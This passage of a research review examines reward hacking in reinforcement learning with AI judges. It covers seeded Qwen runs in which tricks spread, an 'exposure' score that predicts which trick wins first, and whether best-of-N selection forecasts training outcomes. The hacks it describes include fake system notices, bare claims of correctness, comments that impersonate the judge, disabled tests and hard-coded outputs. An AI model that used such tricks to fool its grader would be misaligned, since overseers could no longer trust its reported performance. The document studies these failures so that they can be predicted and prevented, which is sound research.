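In an invented example with 256 answers per step, a common trick appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1, rewards per step. A more convincing trick appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. The common trick should therefore spread first, although someone who tested only the judge would expect the convincing one to win.

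If a trick must be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before it spreads quickly, doubling its exposure should halve the time it takes to reach that point. The growth rule in the previous section gives nearly the same result, because when the judge rejects most ordinary answers, a nonsense string's reward gap is close to its false-positive rate.

### The seeded runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that almost never produces such tricks unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the study's 14 patterns, which included lone punctuation marks, fake system notices and bare assertions that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 strings.

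Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The experimenters split the strings into three groups and rotated the doses across three starting policies, so every string appeared at every dose. The judge is equally susceptible to a given string in all three cases, while the policy's habit of producing it changes, so a difference in outcome must come from that habit or from competition with the other planted habits.

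The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 paired each of the three starting policies with each of four judges, once on hard questions and once on easy ones. Nine more used three other judges on hard questions, and the remaining three used a policy without planted strings. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 questions from outside its training set twice. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that showed it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

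Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard questions. In all 12, the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. On the first 24 runs, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate looks small, probably because many strings fool almost no judge and any sensible score ranks them low. The count of winners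 is the harder test, but the 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent trials.

The results also explain the puzzle about the two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. In runs on hard questions with the same three starting policies, the fine-tuned judge was hacked in all three and the original in one. That was the only run against the original in which any pattern's exposure passed 1.92. No pattern below that level spread widely in any of the main runs.

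Timing followed exposure closely too. The step t at which the first pattern took off was about

$$t \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

which would put the common trick at about step 89 and the convincing one at about step 119.

### Predictions recorded in advance

A formula could fit 12 past runs partly by luck, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In four of these, they repeated an earlier run but had a rule reject one of the patterns, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Predictions based on exposure were right for three of the four winners, while those based on the false-positive rate were right for none. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the winner didn't change. In the other two, it blocked the earlier winner, and another pattern took its place. This delayed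 exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

The remaining six runs each started from a policy with just two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of its fine-tuning examples. One pattern was more common, and the other fooled the judge more often. The percentages in the table show how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

| Judge | Pattern with higher exposure | Other pattern | Predicted step | Actual step | Other pattern took off |
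|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 2.1%, 61%, exposure 3.33 | Bare assertion: 0.6%, 90%, exposure 1.35 | 82 | 60 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 2.2%, 61%, exposure 3.37 | Bare assertion: 0.4%, 90%, exposure 0.89 | 81 | 50 | Step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace: 2.5%, 69%, exposure 4.33 | "Thought process:": 0.7%, 86%, exposure 1.46 | 62 | 40 | Step 50 |
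| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace: 2.6%, 69%, exposure 4.55 | "Thought process:": 0.6%, 86%, exposure 1.24 | 59 | 40 | Step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bare assertion: 1.4%, 90%, exposure 3.23 | Fake system notice: 1.9%, 30%, exposure 1.43 | 84 | 60 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Bare assertion: 1.6%, 90%, exposure 3.66 | Fake system notice: 2.0%, 30%, exposure 1.55 | 74 | 50 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure took off first in all six runs. In the first four, that pattern fooled the judge less often than the other one did, and in the last two, the policy produced it less often. All six takeoffs came earlier than the central prediction but within the recorded 90% windows.

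### Why hard questions matter

On easy questions, some patterns reached exposures of up to 9.4, far above any in the table, but they did not become more common during training. This is mostly because GRPO compares answers within each group.

If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The 7/8 comes from defining the standard deviation slightly differently than in the first section, and makes the values a little smaller.) Early in training, the judges that policies hacked accepted around 20% of answers to hard questions, which gives an advantage of 1.87, and around 64% of answers to easy questions, which gives 0.70. An accepted trick is therefore reinforced about 2.7 times as strongly on a hard question as on an easy one.

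For training to favor a string that replaces the solution, the judge must also accept the string more often than it would have accepted the solution. The string's average advantage is proportional to FPR − q, its own acceptance rate minus the average answer's. When q is 20%, the common trick's 60% acceptance rate puts it 40 points ahead of the average answer. When q is 64%, it is 4 points behind, so training makes it rarer, even though its exposure is still 3.1. The convincing trick is still 26 points ahead. Once q exceeds 30%, the convincing trick gets the larger total push, despite being half as common.

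Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that takes this into account:

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here q₀ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers. The AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the new score is lower for the patterns that stayed flat on easy questions. The new score also explains the one failed prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. Exposure predicted that the fake system notice would win, but the judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and ordinary answers 26% of the time, so using the notice could barely raise the acceptance rate.

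The comparison is flawed because the hard and easy questions came from different mixtures of two datasets. The difference in acceptance rates persists within one of the datasets, but nobody trained a policy on that dataset alone.

Tricks can still spread when questions are easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a small Llama model earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver" in short pieces of prose. When the visible task was so easy that every answer got full marks, the word appeared in half of all answers by step 47. Reaching that level took 58 steps in one version of a hard but learnable task and 77 in another, and 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible. The bonus was added to the task score, so using the word still raised the reward when the task score was perfect. A judge that gives graded scores might reward flattering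 phrases similarly, whereas a lone brace can earn reward only by replacing the solution.

### Early leads and later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy and predicts only the first trick to take off. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern took off later and had replaced the first by step 300. Its exposure before training was at most 1.46, lower than that of any trick that took off in the main runs.

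The advantage formula shows why this happens. When the common trick first appears, it competes with ordinary answers that the judge accepts about 20% of the time. Once it appears in nearly every answer, it competes mostly with itself, and the average acceptance rate is about 60%. The common trick then has no advantage left, while the convincing trick is 30 points above average and starts to spread. Six of Lyu and colleagues' runs had a later takeoff of this kind, and in each the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate.

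A takeover still requires the policy to try the second trick occasionally. In the first run in the table, the bare assertion fooled the judge on 90% of problems, against 61% for the claim of authority. But the policy had stopped producing the bare assertion by the time it would have had the advantage, so the claim of authority remained dominant.

A toy model from Geodesic reproduces both the early lead and the later switch. The policy chooses among a few actions with fixed average rewards, and the underlying score of action i, which sets its probability, changes at the rate

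$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where p is the action's probability, r its reward and r̄ the policy's current average reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 because the policy can solve only 80% of tasks, hacking always earns 1, and failing earns nothing. If the policy starts with 20% honest work and 1% hacking, the average reward is 0.17 and honest work gets about 15 times the push that hacking gets. The policy learns to work honestly. Then the average reward approaches 0.8, honest work stops gaining, and hacking has the only advantage left. With enough further training the policy switches.

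Real training estimates these pushes from a limited number of samples, so in Geodesic's simulations identical starting policies ended up with different behavior depending on which actions they happened to sample in the first few steps. Some starting policies led to honest work when Geodesic calculated the updates exactly, but led to hacking in some of the runs that used samples.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved two results about policies that choose among fixed behaviours in this way. Behaviours with less than the maximum reward eventually die out, and between two behaviours that share the maximum, whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead. So if two tricks fool the judge equally often, starting habits decide between them permanently. If one fools the judge more often, starting habits decide only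 which one leads at first and for how long, though a real run may well end before the more effective trick overtakes the other. The theory can also fail in practice, as in the first run in the table, because a rare string can disappear from the samples even though its probability in the equations never reaches zero.

They also showed this kind of selection in a small language model. After fine-tuning, the model answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Training only on questions labelled A made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. The reward had mostly changed how often the model used each of two habits it already had.

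Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, treat all accepted wrong answers as one group and ask when its share q of the accepted answers grows. (This is a different q from the acceptance rate above.) For a judge that never rejects a right answer, they find that it grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

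Each s̄ is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of one group fastest, where H stands for hacks, G for right answers and N for rejected ones. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the directions stay the same, so being common helps hacks become more common. While hacks are rare, their growth depends almost entirely on the first term, which is positive if learning to give right answers instead of rejected ones favours hacks even more than right answers. A confident, tidy layout might benefit in this way, but a lone brace probably wouldn't, because learning to solve problems makes the model less likely to produce it.

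### Where universality enters

The false-positive rate in these calculations is an average over 471 problems, so a string scores higher if it works on more of them. Several of the judges always give the same verdict on the same answer to the same question. For those judges, a false-positive rate of 69% means that the string always works on 69% of the problems and never on the rest. A string that worked on only one problem would have a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Even if it appeared in 4% of all answers, it would receive only one reward every 46 steps.

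A question-specific mistake also earns few rewards, because its question rarely comes up. Even if the policy made the mistake in half its answers to one of the 2,229 hard training problems, and the judge always accepted it, it would earn only about 17 rewards in a whole run. The patterns that took off first in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. A mistake confined to one problem might need far fewer rewards to become established there, but it would barely affect the policy's answers as a whole.

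On this account, broad tricks win because they receive rewards more often. The effect of each reward must also carry over to other questions through shared weights, the basis of the argument in the previous section. This seems to have happened in the runs, since the patterns became much more common on questions outside the training set.

Exposure has to refer to something the policy can learn as a single behaviour, though. Suppose the policy gets 83% of hard questions wrong and the judge accepts 4% of those wrong answers. Together, the accepted answers receive about 8.5 undeserved rewards per step, more than any pattern in the table. Their combined exposure might predict a great deal if they share something, such as a confident tone, but it predicts nothing if they have nothing in common, because rewarding one then does little to make the others more likely.

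Lyu and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether reinforcement learning favors universal tricks over question-specific ones, because all 14 of its patterns are strings that a policy could submit as an answer to any question. It shows only which of several potentially universal tricks wins.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen models on coding problems where a program could earn full reward by passing a few visible example tests. At first, most of the programs that passed only those tests were ordinary faulty attempts. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate as training continued. Listing the outputs works on any problem with visible tests, while a faulty program passes only if the tests miss its particular fault. Here a universal trick overtook question-specific ones that were initially more common, although listing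 the outputs probably also succeeded more often per attempt, and the grader was a set of tests rather than a language model.

Deng and colleagues also estimated how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. The effect varied by problem, and the three problems with the strongest estimated effect all drew shortcuts or hard-coded answers. Exposure doesn't account for this variation, so two tricks with equal exposure could spread at different speeds if one happened to be rewarded on problems with a stronger effect on others.

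### What the starting rate leaves out

The same study shows that the starting rate can mislead when used to compare whole training runs. Across 325 runs, some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the point where half their answers were hacks. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and chance all affected the timing. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compare tricks within a run, where all these settings are the same. Some of the effects fit their account. More answers per problem made runs reach that point sooner, as a larger N should, and so did putting easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for the end, where correct programs are too rare to compete with a hack.

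Whether a trick tends to appear in good or bad answers can matter as much as how often it appears. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one artificial bias at a time, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. They measured whether the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers or in bad ones early in training. In three settings, features that appeared about equally often in both began to spread rapidly within 116 steps. Two features that were much more typical of bad answers took more than 450 steps. Training reinforces a feature common in good answers along with those answers, but when a feature is common in bad answers, its bonus has to make up for the marks they lose.

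*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that fine-tuning can introduce the trick that later wins. It used a number puzzle in which the policy could edit both the problem file and the test file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their first training on the task. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on a stronger model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, and several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost always disabled the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without the fine-tuning changed the target number instead. Both exploits earned full reward, so the choice presumably came from what each policy tended to try, though the two models also differed in size. Llama 3.1 8B didn't learn to cheat even after the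 fine-tuning.

### Tricks too rare to sample

In the three control runs without planted strings, no pattern took off within 300 steps. The account predicts this, but it also means that the main evidence concerns habits the experimenters planted. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 natural examples, the 14 patterns together would have had an exposure below 0.03. The timing formula would then put the first takeoff at around step 10,000, far outside the range of the data it is based on. Running that long is impractical for a small experiment, but DeepSeek's large run lasted 10,400 steps.

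Prime Intellect found no starting frequency low enough to keep a rewarded word from spreading. In another set of runs, the Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" had a starting exposure of about 0.2, a tenth of the lowest level at which anything took off in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher, and its bonus always rewarded the word, so the 1.92 threshold shouldn't be treated as universal.

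If a trick is too rare to show up in a few thousand samples, a developer would need another way to estimate its propensity. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* explores importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where hacks are more common and then corrects for the difference. If the estimated rate multiplied by the number of answers in a run were many orders of magnitude below one, the run would be very unlikely to produce a hacking policy. However, countless different texts can carry out the same hack, so an estimate that misses most of them will be too low.

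The choice of policy may also matter. Lyu and colleagues trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with whole-number answers. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that later Qwen models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, and that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, after fine-tuning, carried hacking over to new problems much more readily. A policy like GPT-OSS might need fewer early rewards before a trick spread. A stronger policy might also find tricks outside the list of 14, and an audit couldn't calculate their exposure if nobody had thought to test them.

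## The view that best-of-N selection already shows where training leads

Few researchers can run reinforcement learning on a frontier model, but anyone who can pay for samples can draw fifty answers from one and check which of them a judge picks. If the picked answers are wrong more often than the model's ordinary answers, training against that judge will probably make the model worse. Several research groups have therefore used this method, called best-of-N selection, as a stand-in for training. They include Arcadia Alignment, whose study introduced the phrase "universal judge-hacking" for a problem the method might miss.

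### Why selection might be enough

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for opposing answers to reading-comprehension questions. They made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that did best with a judge. Dan Valentine, a co-author, called this "a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of RL training" in an online discussion of the paper, but added that real training would apply a lot more optimisation pressure.

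Anthropic used the same shortcut in 2023 to decide whether a debate experiment was worth running with reinforcement learning. Sampling more arguments and keeping the most convincing one raised a debater's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. Reinforcement learning also raised the rating, and applying selection to the trained debater raised it further. Selection and training therefore both increase the win rate, though they could do so with different arguments.

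Selection also makes it easier to study a debate one player at a time. Here, a proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it and the judge decides whether the solution is right. Reinforcement learning usually changes both players at once, which makes it hard to tell whose improvement affected the solutions' accuracy. With a stock of samples, an experimenter can strengthen either player alone by recalculating which samples that player would choose. Selection also has no learning rate, so a badly chosen one can't explain a disappointing result.

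### Fifty solutions, fifty critiques, twenty rebuttals

For each question, Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the debating model. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, each question cost about $500, plus $3 for the judge. The 28 questions in the main experiment cost roughly $14,000 in total.

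The questions came from three benchmarks with objective checks: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F-LEAN (theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids). Arcadia Alignment picked questions that Sonnet got right in one to four of eight attempts, so selection could either raise or lower accuracy.

The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, was weaker than Sonnet and answered yes or no in a single token. A solution's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the proposer's win rate was the average of these scores. Best-of-N needs fine-grained scores like these to rank solutions. If a judge reasoned at length and voted five times, many solutions would tie at five votes out of five.

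The experimenters didn't have to draw new samples for each value of N. Suppose a pool contains N solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, and best-of-n draws n of them with replacement. The solution of rank k wins with probability

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw beats rank k, and the second is the chance that every draw falls below it. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. As n increases, the estimates depend on fewer solutions and so get noisier.

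A critic complicates the ranking because a solution's score then depends on which critique the judge reads. Arcadia Alignment first applied best-of-m to each solution's critiques, favouring those that lowered the judge's score the most, and calculated the solution's expected score against that critic. It then ranked the solutions by expected score, applied best-of-n, and calculated the probability that the selected solution was correct. Rebuttals add another selection step of the same kind.

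One programming problem shows what the inner step does. Sonnet had guessed a formula from a single example, and the formula was wrong. One critique failed to find a case where it broke, and the judge gave the solution 0.59. Another critique tried a tree with two branches of length one, announced that the formula gave 6 where the right answer was 4, and brought the score down to zero. If half the critiques were of each kind, an ordinary critic would leave the solution with an expected score of about 0.3, while a best-of-10 critic would leave it with almost nothing. (The right answer is actually 5. The formula does fail on this case, but the critique that convinced the judge had botched its own arithmetic.)

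### Higher win rates, lower accuracy

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, so twenty draws were enough to produce judge-hacking without any training. On ARC-AGI-1, the same procedure with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Whether a judge is safe to optimise against therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

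Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and miniF2F-LEAN. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on miniF2F-LEAN it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate.

To check whether the gains came from longer transcripts, which give the models more room to work through the problem, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on miniF2F-LEAN. The overall pattern also held on a random sample of 30 questions that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

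Surprisingly, making the critic stronger had almost no effect on average. Accuracy with a best-of-10 critic was within the margin of error of accuracy with an unselected one, and strengthening the rebuttals added just as little. But a stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mostly by finding numerical counterexamples, and did harm on one question where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample.

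This null result is weaker than it looks, because even the unselected critic gave each solution a score averaged over 50 critiques, which is much less noisy than a score from one critique. In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers measured the two effects separately and found that averaging over critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critiques added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A training run that had enough compute for only one critique per solution would lose most of the benefit of averaging. The critics also had to write without any hidden reasoning, so they often made themselves less credible by raising several false objections before a real one. The result has not carried over to training so far, since a frozen critic did no better than no critic in preliminary reinforcement learning runs by Kenton and colleagues.

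### How far ten draws move a policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the usual reference for comparing selection with training. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a policy against one small model at a time, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. They used the gold model's score to measure whether the answers were really getting better.

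They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n they used the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With ten draws this is 2.30 − 0.90, or 1.40. Their curves use its square root, d, which is 1.18 for ten draws. The gold score R, measured from the starting policy, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

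$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α gives the initial gain and β gives the rate at which exploitation of the small reward model reduces it. Under selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and takes about 2.7 times that distance to return to its starting value, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the selection curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. If accuracy on LiveCodeBench follows a curve of this shape, it peaks before d = 1.43, the distance for twenty draws. That is very early and suggests that the judge is easy to exploit on programming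 problems.

Later work has corrected the KL formula and supported the general shape of the curves. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence, and that this bound can be far too high. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 for any number of draws, while the formula grows without limit. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where n is the number of draws and δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. For ten draws of long solutions, each with a probability of at most one in 10,000, the error is less than 0.02, so the formula's value of 1.40 is a good estimate.

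*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the human's place. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

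$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the small reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving the policy further stops paying once K passes about log M, because the reward model doesn't contain enough information to guide it. In their theoretical model, where answer quality follows a normal distribution, no method can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, which is 1.67 for K = 1.40. Picking the best of ten answers with a perfect judge gains 1.54. Selection therefore uses its small budget very efficiently, and a better method would have little to add at the same distance. The law held for best-of-N and for a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, though neither of these involves gradient training. An AI judge that works from a prompt also has no obvious M.

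### Whether the slope carries over

Arcadia Alignment anticipated the objection that best-of-N uses about as many samples as a single training step, while training takes many steps. It replied that selection acts directly on the outputs, whereas a training step changes them through a small change to the weights. In its experiments, selection raised the win rate by more than 20 points, far more than one training step would. It also cited the hacking on LiveCodeBench as a sign that the selection pressure was strong enough to be informative.

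Its more interesting reply is about how accuracy changes with win rate. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection to reach a similar result, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two. When they plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Arcadia Alignment takes this to mean that training moves further along a similar curve, and expects "the slope, not the height" to carry over to real training. If a ten-point gain in win rate comes with a two-point drop in accuracy under selection, it should come with about the same drop in training, although training may go on to gain another thirty points of win rate.

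The evidence only partly supports this view. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the small model's score than best-of-N did to achieve the same gold score, and later reached a higher peak. The slopes were similar but not equal, and early on, where best-of-10 operates, the reward looked more trustworthy under selection than it was in training. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might not hold once policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They worked with GPT-3 models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were much weaker than Sonnet 4.6. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

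Best-of-N results can also be misleading about which judge to use for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on a new benchmark. Benchmark scores closely tracked how well the models worked for best-of-N but predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. Those results could drop sharply if the reward model came from a different model family than the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. This is because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the speed of training can also depend on how far apart they are.

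### Rare tricks and shared weights

Suppose that a closing phrase appears in one answer in 1,000 on every question, and that the judge always gives answers with the phrase its highest score. Best-of-10 keeps such an answer whenever it draws one, with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%$$

The phrase is still too rare to notice. If training doubled its share at each update, nine doublings would multiply the share by 512 and bring it to about half of all answers. This somewhat overestimates the growth, which has to slow down as the phrase becomes common. If a policy instead samples two answers, keeps the better one and learns to reproduce the result perfectly, nine rounds are equivalent to best-of-512, and the phrase ends up in 40% of answers.

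| Draws per question | KL divergence (formula) | Distance d | Selected answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 2.0% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | Nearly 100% |

The table suggests that whether a trick is too rare to find depends partly on the budget. Calls in the Arcadia Alignment experiment averaged about one cent each, so several thousand solutions to one question might cost tens of dollars without critiques and rebuttals. A pool that large would show whether the judge has a weakness that the policy occasionally finds. Including critiques and rebuttals for every solution would raise the cost to tens of thousands of dollars per question.

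Best-of-N selection can't show whether a trick will spread across questions, even with an unlimited budget. It doesn't change the policy, so finding the phrase on the first question leaves its share on the second at 0.1%. In training, if the habit transfers through the shared weights, the nine doublings could come from nine different questions, and the policy might then use the phrase half the time on a tenth question it had never seen.

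Selection is also biased towards question-specific hacks. Ten draws will often include a mistake that is common on one question, but will almost never include a phrase that is rare on all of them. Working on many questions doesn't make a trick more likely to be selected on any one of them. In the 1,400 solutions that Arcadia Alignment sampled for its main questions, a phrase that occurs in one in 1,000 solutions would turn up once or twice, and someone reading the transcripts would have little reason to think it was more than a fluke.

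Theoretical results linking selection to reinforcement learning don't remove this difference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-N becomes equivalent, in the limit, to reinforcement learning with a constraint on KL divergence. The solution to the usual form of that problem, which penalises divergence from the starting policy, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

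where π_ref is the starting policy, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and β here sets the strength of the penalty. The new probability of an answer depends on the starting policy and the rewards for that question alone. Rewards on other questions don't enter the formula, because the ideal policy can adjust its answers to every question separately. A real network can't, and the argument for universal hacks depends on that limitation. The proofs therefore support best-of-N as a guide to what training would do on one question at a time, which is how Arcadia Alignment used it.

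Training has sometimes made a rare behaviour dominant. In number-puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models fine-tuned on a few cheating examples cheated at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but in two Qwen models the rate later peaked above 80%. Sampling ten answers per question at the start would have given little sign of this. The grader was a set of tests, so the experiments are evidence about how fast a rare habit can grow, not about AI judges.

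*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards. In several settings, hacks were more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, so training had produced new failures as well as leaving old ones in place. The comparison doesn't show whether best-of-N on the starting model would have selected the same hacks.

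Kenton and colleagues come closest to the case that Arcadia Alignment had in mind. When they trained a policy against a judge with no critic, the policy began to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. This is what a universal hack would look like, although Kenton and colleagues did not measure how much the comments alone raised the judge's acceptance of wrong answers. Best-of-N on the starting policy could have turned up an occasional comment of this kind, but it could not have shown that such comments would spread to almost every solution during training.

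## The view that judges reward plausible answers, with no common trick needed

The wrong answers that fooled the judges in Wang's runs contain nothing as easy to spot in a transcript as a comment that impersonates the judge. An AI agent working for Wang classified the first error in 220 accepted answers that didn't match the answer key. It found a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. Most of the other 11 either were right answers that the scoring program had misread or had a fair case against the key. The accepted wrong answers weren't padded either, and were usually shorter than rejected ones.

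A policy may learn to fool a judge without any common trick. A judge without a reference answer can only assess how correct an answer looks, and some wrong answers look correct. The judge accepts these from the start, and training moves the policy towards them, with a different mistake on each question. Zhou calls this region of plausible wrong answers a "false-positive basin".

### An audit with a hidden answer key

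Zhou's main experiment, published in July 2026, used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 maths questions and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. The hidden answer key covered 1,319 separate test questions.

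The judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that used the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so DPO alone doesn't explain the widening.

Accuracy was low by design, because Zhou had the policy answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first. This left a lot of room for hacking. Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate in the first section's formula gives

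$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{FPR} - \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-\text{accuracy}$$

so the judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong. With accuracy at 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the policies could reason at length, they began with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The headline figure therefore applies to policies that get most answers wrong, which may well include a strong policy on very hard problems.

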